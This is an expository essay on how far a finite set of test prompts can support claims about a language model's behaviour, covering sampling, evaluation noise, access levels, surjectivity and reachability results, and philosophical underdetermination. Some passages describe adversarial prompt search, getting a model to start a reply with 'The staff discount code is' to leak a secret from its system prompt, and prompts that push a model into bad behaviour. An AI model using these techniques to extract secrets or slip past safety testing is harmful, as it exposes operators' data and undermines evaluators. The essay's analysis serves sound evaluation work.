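# How much of a language model's behaviour a finite set of prompts can reveal

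## Prompts, outputs and the claims a test can support

A large language model is a computer program that receives a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text in reply. Companies use such models to answer customers, write code and summarise documents. Before a company puts a model to use, a tester usually sends it prompts, reads the replies and draws a conclusion about how it will behave in use. Nearly all the prompts that customers later send will differ from the ones the tester tried, so the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. How far beyond the evidence the tester can justifiably go depends on what the tester is claiming, how the tester chose the prompts, and what can safely be assumed about how the model's response to one prompt relates to its response to another.

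### From a prompt to a distribution over outputs

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark. All of them come from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. *LLMs as Function Approximators* (Schlangen, 2024) describes a model, at the technical level, as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over that vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after the words "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token and 0.33 to "the", with the remainder spread over other tokens.

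Before there are probabilities there are scores. The network computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, its logit, and a simple formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary.

T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. With only two candidate tokens and logits of 2 and 1, the first token has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5, and its probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero. Machine Learning Mastery's *How LLMs Choose Their Words* describes two more settings. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. These settings matter to a tester because the operator can change them, which changes the token probabilities even when the network and prompt stay the same.

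To write a reply, the system draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Once the settings and a stopping rule are fixed, every prompt therefore has an output distribution, which gives a probability for each possible reply. Exact wordings are often improbable even when the meaning is stable. For example, a reply of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.12. Testers mostly score a property of the reply, such as whether it states the right price, and ignore the exact wording.

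Two practical details complicate this picture. First, the text that reaches the network usually begins with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the user's text, so someone who tests a product through its chat window controls only the later part of the prompt. Second, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services return varying answers even at temperature zero, where the system always picks the most likely token and the output ought to be the same every time. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation, which is that the number of requests the server processes in one batch varies with load. Batch size affects rounding in the arithmetic, and a tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the system picks.

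### The size of the prompt space

The prompt space is the set of all token sequences that a model accepts as input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, prompts of exactly 20 tokens, the length of a short sentence. Trying a billion of them every second would take about 3 × 10⁸³ years. Current models accept tens of thousands of tokens, and the number of prompts of 10,000 tokens is a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros.

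Most of these sequences are gibberish that no customer would type, but excluding them would still leave too many to test. If only one 20-token sequence in 10⁶⁰ made sense, 10⁴⁰ sensible prompts would remain, and the same machine would need more than 10²³ years to run them.

Programmers met this problem long ago, with far fewer possible inputs. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) calculated that testing a circuit on all 2⁵⁴ multiplications of two 27-bit integers would take more than 10,000 years, at some tens of microseconds each. The circuit will only ever perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications, but its users want every one to be correct because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. The same reasoning applies directly to language models. Dijkstra concluded that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their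 absence.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the maxim is too strong if taken literally. If a function has finitely many inputs, a tester can in principle try them all, and a test does establish correctness for the inputs it includes. But a language model's output is random, so even for a tested prompt, one good reply does not show that the next will be good.

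### Too few prompts, too few samples

A test can thus fall short by including too few prompts or by drawing too few replies to each. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity from statistics. Let A be the score of one reply to one randomly drawn question x, say 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Then

Var(A) = Var over x of the expected score on x + average over x of the variance of the score on x.

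Wang calls the first term data variance, because it comes from questions differing in difficulty. The second is called prediction variance, because it comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. If a tester draws n questions and takes k replies to each, the variance of the average score is the first term divided by n plus the second divided by n × k. Taking more replies per question shrinks only the second term.

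Two models can both average 50 per cent but behave differently. Model A is always right on half of all questions and always wrong on the other half, while model B has an even chance of being right on every question. A tester who asks 100 random questions once each cannot tell them apart, since both give about 50 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 5. Asking each question ten times reveals the difference, because only B will get the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. The repetition also reduces the standard error of B's average from 5 percentage points to about 1.6, but A's stays at 5 because its score depends only on which questions the tester drew.

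Both prediction noise and data noise matter in practice. Wang measured them for pairs of models answering the same questions and found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels when their scores are compared. This cancellation does not occur when testing a single model. And if a model fails only on a few unusual prompts, repeating the ordinary ones will not reveal those failures.

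### Four kinds of claim

Suppose an online furniture shop uses a language model to answer its customer chat. Let q(x) be the probability that the reply to any given prompt x contains a particular fault. The shop might want very different kinds of assurance.

A retailer might want to know that the model quotes the wrong returns deadline in fewer than 3 per cent of customers' questions about returns. This is a claim about an average rate, the mean of q(x) over a stated distribution of prompts, where q(x) is the probability that the model quotes the wrong deadline in response to prompt x. The figure has no meaning without that distribution. A rate measured on the tester's prompts (the evaluation distribution) need not hold for customers' prompts (the deployment distribution).

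Or the shop might want fewer than one conversation in a million to end with the model granting a refund that the shop does not owe. This is also an average of q(x), but one so small is harder to check by sampling. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, a tester who samples 1,000 conversations has about one chance in a thousand of seeing a case. At ten times that rate, the chance is still only about one in a hundred. The tester should expect to see no cases at either rate. A tail probability is the probability of a behaviour so rare that an ordinary sample would probably miss it.

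A privacy officer would instead want assurance that no message a customer could type will make the model reveal another customer's address. This claim concerns the largest value of q(x), rather than the average, across a task family, which is the whole set of tasks for which the claim should hold. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) formally defines a task as a distribution over test items and a judge that scores the model's output. In its example of addition, every pair of whole numbers is a separate task, and the claim "this model can add" covers all the pairs. A good average guarantees little about the worst task. If 2 per cent of the shop's questions concern warranties and the model gets all of them wrong, it can still answer 98 per cent of questions correctly overall.

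The fourth kind of claim starts from a particular output. The shop has a staff discount code, and the manager wants to know whether any prompt, however strange, would lead the model to print it. A model's range of outputs is the set of outputs it can produce for at least one prompt, so the manager is asking whether the code is in that range. The privacy officer's claim was about customers' messages, but this one covers the whole prompt space.

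Dijkstra's asymmetry applies to both the address and the discount code. A single reply containing a stranger's address refutes the privacy claim, and a single reply containing the code proves that the code is in the range. Ten million harmless replies settle neither question. Wu and colleagues note that another model could match an unrestricted model on every tested prompt and behave differently on the rest. No single reply can settle the average rate, but a random sample steadily narrows the estimate as it grows.

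This is why counting prompts is a poor way to measure coverage. Coverage is the part of the prompt space, or of the behaviour, about which a set of queries (prompts paired with their outputs) supports a conclusion. A thousand randomly drawn conversations include almost none of the prompt space, but they support a decent estimate of an average over the distribution they came from. For the privacy claim, the same conversations are evidence about little more than themselves, unless something links them to the others.

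Wu and colleagues count a testing procedure as successful if, for every model in the class under consideration, the procedure's estimate lies within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee must hold for every model because the tester does not know which one is being tested. Random sampling meets this standard for an average, regardless of the model's internals. Whether a procedure can meet it for a worst-case claim depends on which models the tester can justifiably rule out beforehand.

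### Observed behaviour and dispositions

A model's dispositions are what it would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. The term comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the stock example of a glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. By that analysis, a model's output distribution for a prompt nobody has sent is already definite, because the weights (the numbers inside the network set by training) and the sampling settings determine it. A test produces a finite record of observed behaviour, from which the tester has to infer the dispositions.

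Prompting a model leaves its weights unchanged, so a tester can send the same prompt again from the same starting point. In this respect a model is easier to study than a glass, which may break when struck. Wang remarks that human subjects don't allow this kind of repetition either, since they cannot completely forget what they thought the first time. Testers can repeat a prompt this way only as long as the company keeps serving the same version of the model.

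A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck. Some philosophers hold that the glass keeps its disposition to break and that the packing masks it. Others reply that the wrapped glass is disposed only to break when struck *without the packing*. Testers face a similar problem with chat products, which have filters that block certain prompts and replies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such guardrails can hide what the underlying model is capable of. Testers don't need to settle the philosophical dispute, but they do need to include the system prompt, filters and sampling settings in their claims. Evidence that the shop's chat does not reveal addresses may be no evidence that the model does not reveal them when the filter is off.

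### What the tester can see

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the tester can send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as logits or token log probabilities, and may allow further training on the tester's own data. With white-box access, the tester can inspect and alter the internal activations and compute gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean access to a deployed product's logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not to the weights of the model inside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

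Logits mainly help with the shortage of samples. Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" one time in a thousand. A tester who sees only outputs needs thousands of repetitions to estimate that rate, while one who sees token probabilities can get it from a single query. The gain is smaller for long replies, because a model can grant an undeserved refund in many different wordings, each with its own probability. Logits give no direct information about the model's behaviour on prompts the tester never sends.

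White-box access can help there, because a tester can use gradients to search for prompts that trigger a fault, or look for traces of the fault in the activations. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods uncovered behaviour that input-output testing had missed. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives a gap between black-box and white-box testing for models whose behaviour depends on a hidden context that test prompts rarely trigger. In its framework, black-box testing leaves an error that the tester cannot remove, but probing the model's internals avoids it.

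Even black-box testers differ in which prompts they may send. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) considers a tester who sees only the model's outputs on a fixed test set, which the developer may have used to train the model. The model could then be right on the test questions and wrong elsewhere. Talwar proves that accurate evaluation is possible here only if the distribution of questions is concentrated, or nearly concentrated, on a small number of them. He also considers testers who can send further prompts of their own, and connects this case to older work on program testing.

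Dijkstra wanted programmers to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. Sampling could never demonstrate that a program was correct, so he wanted them to give their programs a structure that would let them prove it. Language models are not written this way. Training sets billions of weights, and having a copy of them does not by itself reveal how the model will respond to an untried prompt. To draw conclusions beyond the tested prompts and averages over the distribution they came from, a tester must assume some relationship between the model's responses to different prompts. This assumption, called a structural hypothesis, allows responses to tested prompts to provide evidence about responses to untested ones.

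## Which outputs a model can produce at all

The furniture shop's manager can't rule out that the model could output the staff discount code, no matter how many replies leave it out. But some facts about what the model can output follow from how it is built, and can be established without querying it.

### Every string has some probability

The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities using exponentials. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token in the vocabulary has a probability above zero after every prompt. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. If the system samples from the whole distribution, every string of tokens within the length limit is therefore a possible reply to every prompt, a property statisticians call full support.

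By this argument the range includes the discount code, but it also includes every other string of the same length, and it would include the code even for a model that had never been given it. Suppose a particular reply has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 10⁻³ given the ones before it. The reply then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰, and a machine drawing a billion replies a second would take about 3 × 10¹³³ years, on average, to produce it once. On a real computer the probability can be exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic at temperature 1, a token's probability rounds to zero if its logit is more than about 104 below the highest one.

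The same 50 tokens might be almost certain after a different prompt, such as one that contains them and asks the model to repeat them. This makes the manager's question trivial in a second way, since anyone who already knows the code can put it in the prompt. The manager presumably cares about prompts that do not contain the code, and about probabilities large enough to matter. A useful question about the range therefore has to specify which prompts are allowed and how probable the output must be.

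### Sampling settings change the range

Top-k and top-p sampling set some probabilities to exactly zero. After "So long and thanks for", top-p at 0.5 would leave only "all" (0.44) and "the" (0.33) as possible first words of the reply. With top-k at 50 and a vocabulary of 100,000, at most 50²⁰ (about 10³⁴) of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token replies remain for any one prompt. Another prompt may allow replies that this one excludes, so the model can produce an output if, for at least one prompt, every token in it stays above the cut-off given the tokens before it. Changing the temperature rules out no outputs in principle, as long as it stays above zero.

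Greedy decoding (sampling at temperature zero) gives each prompt exactly one reply if the arithmetic is repeatable, so a model cannot produce more distinct outputs than there are prompts. The prompt and reply must together fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 10,000, there are 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 6,000 tokens but only about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts short enough to leave room for them. Greedy decoding can therefore produce at most one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of these replies. Most of the missing replies are gibberish, and the count does not identify which ones are missing. It also does not rule out any reply as short as a five-token discount code, because there are far more prompts than replies of that length.

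If a product samples at temperature 1 but a tester uses greedy decoding, some replies that customers could receive will never appear in the test, even if the tester tries every prompt.

### The surjectivity theorem

Full support does not guarantee that some input makes a given output the most likely one. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) studies this question by treating a trained network as a deterministic function. A function is surjective if every point in its output space comes from at least one input. For example, on the real numbers, 2x is surjective, but x² is not because no real x gives −1.

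A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, so surjectivity cannot hold for every choice of weights. Jiang and Haghtalab ask whether it holds "almost always", meaning for all weights except a set with zero volume, which training is extremely unlikely to land in.

Their main result concerns transformers, the kind of network behind GPT models. A transformer represents each token as a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which mixes information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position separately. In most modern designs the block first rescales the vectors to a bounded length (layer normalisation, LN), applies the layer f, and adds the original input back in:

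g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Because LN(x) is bounded and f is continuous, the added term f(LN(x)) never exceeds some length M. To reach a target y, we need an x with x = y − f(LN(x)). The map from x to y − f(LN(x)) never produces a vector longer than ‖y‖ + M, so it sends a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map leaves some point in the ball unchanged, and that point is the required input. In one dimension, x plus a bounded continuous term rises without limit in one direction and falls without limit in the other, so it takes every value in between. A chain of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends to the whole stack of blocks. Layers without the normalisation and the added input behave differently.

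| Component | Surjective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron alone (ReLU or GeLU) | Not almost always | A sizeable set of weights puts a floor under one output coordinate |
| Softmax attention alone | Not almost always | For some weights, a bounded first output vector forces a bounded second one |
| Retention, a simpler "linear" attention | Almost always | For almost all weights, ever longer inputs give ever longer outputs |
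| Perceptron or attention with normalisation first and the input added back | Yes | The layer shifts its input by a bounded amount |

Jiang and Haghtalab tested whether they could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, output arbitrary text. Their targets were twenty sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 cannot have seen in training, and twenty-five strings of random words. They used gradient descent to find input vectors, one position at a time, that would make the model output each target, and succeeded for all 45. They conclude that getting a model to reproduce a copyrighted sentence is weak evidence that the sentence was in its training data, especially if the input was unusual.

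But the theorem and the experiment both assume direct control over the input vectors, which someone typing a prompt lacks. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, they can choose from only 100,000 fixed vectors at each position, rather than from a continuous range. The theorem also pairs each output vector with an input vector at the same position, whereas a chat model generates its reply after the prompt and takes its own tokens as further input. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their positive result does not directly cover prompt attacks that exploit this process.

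They prove that surjectivity fails after just two steps of such generation. The whole stack moves the vector at any position by at most some distance C. In the second step the network receives its first output, b₁, as input, so its second output, b₂, must lie within C of b₁. No input can produce a pair of outputs further apart than that. This proof is also about vectors, because it feeds b₁ itself back in, while a deployed model first converts b₁ into a token and then uses that token's fixed embedding. So neither result determines which sentences a typed prompt can produce.

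The last step, from vectors to tokens, also limits what a model can output. Jiang and Haghtalab describe a token's logit as the inner product of the final vector with the token's embedding. If one token's embedding is an average of several others, its logit is the same average of their logits, so it can't be higher than all of them. Except possibly in a tie, greedy decoding will never choose that token, whatever the prompt.

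Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, study which internal states typed prompts can produce. Only finitely many prompts fit in a context window, so they reach only finitely many points in a continuous space of internal states and miss nearly all of it. The paper applies this to activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to stop it refusing requests. It proves that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, no prompt reproduces the steered activations exactly. So if a tester with access to the model's internals gets a harmful answer by steering, that does not show that a customer could get it by typing a prompt.

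The tester also hasn't shown that a customer couldn't get the same text with a prompt. Greedy decoding picks the same token for every final vector in a region, so a prompt can lead to the same text through different activations.

### Prompts as controls

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs can drive a system into a desired state, to prompts made of actual tokens. For a fixed piece of text, it defines the reachable set as all the outputs that greedy decoding can produce when someone puts up to k tokens of their choice before the text.

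"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" (2023) proves that a single attention layer cannot produce some output vectors when the fixed text pulls too strongly in another direction. The pull that k added tokens can overcome is at most proportional to k. For whole models, the paper relies on a search for up to ten tokens that, when added to a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's next one. Across three models of the time, the search succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85 per cent of the time for the 75 tokens the model considered most likely. When targets were drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, it succeeded for about 46 per cent of them on Falcon-7b. Among these successes, a token's original rank had little bearing on how many added tokens were needed. An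 output's very low probability after one prompt therefore tells a tester little about whether a few extra words would make it the model's first choice.

The remaining 54 per cent may be unreachable, or the search may have missed the right prompt. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes much the same situation three years later, with successful prompts establishing a minimum size for the reachable set and theoretical upper limits that apply to self-attention. These experiments also concerned one output token at a time. A single prompt that elicits a five-token discount code has to steer all five tokens.

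Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, made the problem more manageable by asking which kinds of output are reachable, rather than which strings. They divide outputs into N categories and draw prompts at random from a distribution the tester chooses. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of seeing every category that comes up with probability p or more, it is enough to draw

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

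samples. With two categories, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that makes 368. A category that fails to appear counts as unreachable only in a limited sense, namely that prompts from this distribution probably lead to it less than 1 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not carry over to another distribution of prompts.

The way a tester prompts a model can greatly affect which outputs it produces. Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories at various levels of formality and gave feedback over five turns. Without examples in the first request, none of the models could reach every level from at least 90 per cent of the opening messages. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. A tester who used only prompts without examples would have underestimated what Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B can do.

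### Behaviours with non-zero probability

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. They score each sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness, and write the distribution of a model without a prompt as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, with α > 0.

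They assume that the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ after every prompt. They also assume that the two parts are distinguishable: each further sentence drawn from P₋ is, on average, evidence for P₋ over P₊, with a log probability ratio above β. Under these assumptions there is a prompt of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt consists of sentences typical of P₋. Each of them shifts weight towards P₋, much as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses, until P₋ dominates the replies. With α = 10⁻⁹, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough. Making α a thousand times smaller adds less than a sentence and a half. Taking the best of 100 replies, as judged by the behaviour score, adds less than one.

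Even with full support, this does not imply that every output has a prompt that makes it likely. Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, so the mixture assumption adds very little. The result depends mainly on the other two assumptions, and the softmax guarantees neither. It gives the discount code a positive probability even if no part of the model has a persistent tendency to print discount codes. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two parts from a real model, and in their experiments they used models fine-tuned to behave badly as stand-ins for P₋. Later theory has partly moved to other questions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, studies how much alignment training can increase reward for a given shift in the model's output distribution.

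### Whether a likely prompt reaches the output

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that doesn't contain the discount code but leads the model to print it 90 per cent of the time. If customers send that prompt once in 10¹² messages, it adds 9 × 10⁻¹³ to the chance that a given message reveals the code. Other prompts may add more, and estimating their total is a separate problem. The prompts in Wolf and colleagues' proof are sequences of sentences in the style of the bad behaviour, which an ordinary customer would have little reason to write.

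Someone who wants the code will choose prompts differently. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that a suitable input may exist without anyone being able to find it efficiently, and that an attacker who wants the model to produce an exact text must already know that text. But many attacks need only the opening of the text. If the shop has put the code in the system prompt, a customer who gets the model to begin its reply with "The staff discount code is" may well get the rest, because each token depends on the ones before it.

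Jiang and Haghtalab take surjectivity as further evidence that safety training is not a sufficient defence on its own, and contrast such training with filters that check the model's output. A filter can give the manager part of the guarantee that testing cannot. If it blocks every reply containing the exact code, no prompt can make the product output that code, although a reply that spells the code backwards would still get through.

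## Why finite answers fit many different rules

Suppose the furniture shop's tester asks 1,000 different yes-or-no questions about returns, and the model answers all of them correctly. If customers could ask 10⁴⁰ such questions, then 10⁴⁰ − 1,000 remain untested, each with two possible answers. That leaves 2 to the power of (10⁴⁰ − 1,000) complete patterns of answers that fit the test, and only one of them is correct on every question. All these patterns fit the 1,000 answers equally well. Most people would expect the model's pattern to be close to the correct one, and they may well be right, but their reason has to come from something besides those answers.

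Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. Nelson Goodman, W. V. O. Quine and Saul Kripke each made a famous argument of this kind. Sending a model more prompts can help with Goodman's problem, but not with Quine's or Kripke's.

### Grue

Goodman presented his "new riddle of induction" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). He invented the word "grue", which applies to a thing examined before a certain time t if it is green, and to any other thing if it is blue. The original definition appears in slides from the Oxford Philosophical Society.

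An emerald is grue if it is examined before time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t was green, so every one was also grue. A thousand of these emeralds seem to support the claim that all emeralds are green, but they are equally instances of the claim that all emeralds are grue, which implies that emeralds not examined before t are blue. The University of Notre Dame's *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* explains that a generalisation does not always gain support from its instances. Chow points out, in a comparison of Goodman's wording across editions, that no emerald has to change colour for all emeralds to be grue. It would be enough for all the green ones to be examined before t and the rest to be blue.

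Goodman wanted a principle that separates good inductions from bad ones, not a proof that induction works. According to Burke's *Qualities, Universals, Kinds, and the New Riddle of Induction*, he thought that induction can't be justified without using induction, just as deduction can't be justified without using deduction.

The shop's tester faces the same puzzle. Every correct answer in the test fits the rules "right on every question" and "right on the test questions and wrong on all others" equally well. The developer in Talwar's analysis may have trained the model on the test set, which could produce a model that behaves much as the second rule describes.

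Predicates like grue can sometimes make the better prediction. The Oxford slides take an example from chemistry. Every sample of xenon tested before 23 March 1962 had failed to react. On that day Neil Bartlett combined xenon with platinum hexafluoride, and it reacted. The prediction "inert until 23 March 1962, reactive afterwards" would have sounded absurd, but it was closer to the truth than "always inert". The xenon reacted because Bartlett tried a condition that the earlier tests lacked, not because of the date. Burke makes a similar point about people who classed whales as fish because they looked at too few of the animals' features. For someone testing a language model, the equivalent is a feature that no test prompt had, such as a second language or a very long message.

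### Plus and quus

Kripke presented the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he offered it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", without claiming that it was exactly Wittgenstein's view or that he agreed with it himself.

Imagine someone who has done many sums, all with numbers below 57. They now meet 68 + 57 for the first time and answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant a different function, called quus:

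x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

For 56 and 56, plus and quus both give 112. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125, but quus gives 5 because neither number is below 57. If the person meant quus all along, they should answer 5, and 125 is a mistake.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 but questions whether this person meant addition by "plus". Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, quotes Kripke as calling the suggestion that they meant something else wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and Kripke asks what that fact could be. The person's past answers fit both functions. The person may remember learning a procedure for adding, but the sceptic can give the words of the procedure a non-standard meaning too. Kripke considers and rejects further candidates,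 including a special mental state of meaning addition. The sceptic concludes that no fact makes it true that the person meant addition.

Guardo shows that the sceptic does not need a sum the person has never done, although most accounts of the argument, including this one, start from one. In a footnote that few commentators mention, Kripke imagines someone who has thought of every sum in advance and told themselves to answer "125" to "68 + 57". The sceptic can reinterpret that instruction too. Guardo also uses Goodman's trick to define a function called grus. Until now, x grus y has equalled x plus y, but from now on it always equals 5. If "+" means grus, someone who has answered "112" to "56 + 56" a hundred times is wrong to give the same answer now.

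### Gavagai

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, without a dictionary or interpreter. The linguist suspects that "Gavagai" means "rabbit". To check, he asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and records when people agree. Suppose they agree exactly when an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?".

"Gavagai" might still apply to something other than whole rabbits. The encyclopaedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman* suggests rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Anyone who sees a rabbit also sees a rabbit stage, so pointing can't show which one the word applies to. The linguist could ask "Is this the same rabbit as that?", but first he has to translate "the same". The question could also be translated as "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?", and people would answer it the same way.

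Quine lets his linguist know everything the speaker is disposed to say or agree to in all circumstances, which is much more evidence than any tester has. In his general statement of the thesis, one can still pair the speaker's sentences with different sentences so that all those dispositions stay the same, although many of the paired sentences are not equivalent even in a loose sense. His later *Indeterminacy of Translation Again* adds that there is nothing in linguistic meaning beyond what people can gather from observable behaviour. If that is right, there is no further fact about whether the speaker means rabbits or rabbit stages for the linguist to discover.

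| Argument | Evidence allowed | What remains open | Would checking every case settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grue | Everything examined so far | The colour of things nobody has examined | Yes |
| Quus | Past use, plus any fact about the speaker | Which function the speaker meant | No |
| Gavagai | All the speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour | Which translation is correct | No |

### What a benchmark score leaves open

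Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models, treating the training data as the finite history of use. They argue that benchmark success does not establish that a model has acquired a rule, even when the questions differ from the training data, because the test only adds another finite set of cases. Researchers often take such success as a sign that the model has learned something general. Barman and colleagues want tests of whether a model can form a general rule and keep applying it as the inputs grow.

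How much of this a tester should accept depends on which question the tester is asking.

A tester may want to know what the model would output for a prompt nobody has sent. The weights and sampling settings already determine this, so there is a fact to find out, and anyone can investigate it by sending the prompt. Predicting the output from earlier answers is a hard problem of induction, like predicting the colour of the next emerald from those already seen. Kripke's sceptical argument doesn't add to this problem, because that argument is about whether there is a fact to find out at all.

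A model's answers can also fit more than one rule. Suppose a model adds numbers of up to 20 digits correctly and gets longer sums wrong. It could be described as following the rule for addition but making mistakes with long numbers, as a tired person might. It could also be described as correctly following a different rule, one that matches addition only up to 20 digits. Both descriptions fit the model's output on every prompt, so no further prompt can decide between them. Barman and colleagues expect a real rule-follower to get worse gradually as sums get longer, and treat a sudden collapse as a sign that the model lacks the rule. This is a sensible convention, but a system that follows the rule for addition until it runs out of memory could also fail suddenly.

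For most purposes, the shop doesn't need to know which rule the model follows. If the written policy allows 14 days for clearance items and the model says 30, the reply is wrong by the shop's rule, whatever rule the model follows. The same is true of the other claims the shop might make, such as a failure rate or a worst case. Wu and colleagues include a judge in their definition of a task, and these claims need only the judge's rule. If the policy is unclear about a clearance sofa that arrives three weeks late, a manager can decide how to interpret it.

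Kripke's problem arises again when a tester uses a rule to predict answers to untested prompts. Suppose the tester explains a prediction by saying, "The model has learned our returns policy, so it will handle the questions we didn't try." If "has learned our policy" just means that the model would answer every question as the policy requires, that claim already includes the prediction, and the test supports it only as far as induction allows. If it means something more, the outputs alone cannot establish the extra part.

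Barman and colleagues sometimes conflate the two questions. In their experiments, accuracy dropped sharply on sums longer than those in training, and they describe this as a prediction of the plus/quus problem. But no prediction about behaviour follows from Kripke's argument. The person in his story answers 125, and the sceptic could raise the same doubt about a model that added perfectly at every length. The drop is better read as ordinary evidence about neural networks, showing that it can be realistic to suppose a model computes a function that matches addition on familiar inputs and fails elsewhere, though the same hypothesis about a person would be far-fetched.

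### Dispositions

One popular answer to Kripke is that the missing fact is a disposition. In Guardo's formulation, someone means addition by "+" if, for every pair of numbers, they are disposed to give the sum when asked in suitable conditions. This seems to fit a language model better than a person, since a model's dispositions are so definite.

However, a model has no disposition to answer some sums in one prompt, because they don't fit in its context window. Two numbers of a million digits each, for example, are too long for a window of 10,000 tokens. Even a complete table of the model's outputs would therefore fit both addition and a function that differs from addition once the numbers reach a million digits. Some philosophers reply that a disposition to do long sums is made up of dispositions to do simple steps. If this were true of models, it would also help testers.

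The disposition view also has trouble explaining mistakes. If the rule is whatever the model is disposed to output, no output can count as a mistake. The phrase "suitable conditions" is meant to exclude mistakes, but it only works if the tester can describe those conditions without defining them as "the conditions in which the model adds correctly".

Guardo's own objection uses grus, which differs from addition only in that its answer can depend on when the question is asked. People do not ordinarily have dated dispositions. Someone is disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, and has no separate disposition for being asked on their fiftieth birthday. Undated dispositions therefore cannot distinguish addition from grus. If people do have dated dispositions, the sceptic can ask what makes a person's inner state refer to that birthday and not to some other day.

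A model's prompt can include the date. If the operator writes today's date at the top, the model may well have different output distributions for different dates. A tester can investigate a model that behaves like grus in this way by changing the date and looking for differences. The sceptic could still ask what makes the string "1 March 2027" refer to that day, but the shop doesn't need to answer that question.

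Barman and colleagues raise a simpler objection that matters more to the tester. A tester can know that the model has some disposition on untested prompts without knowing which one, and still needs a reason to think that those prompts resemble the tested ones.

### Simplicity and inductive bias

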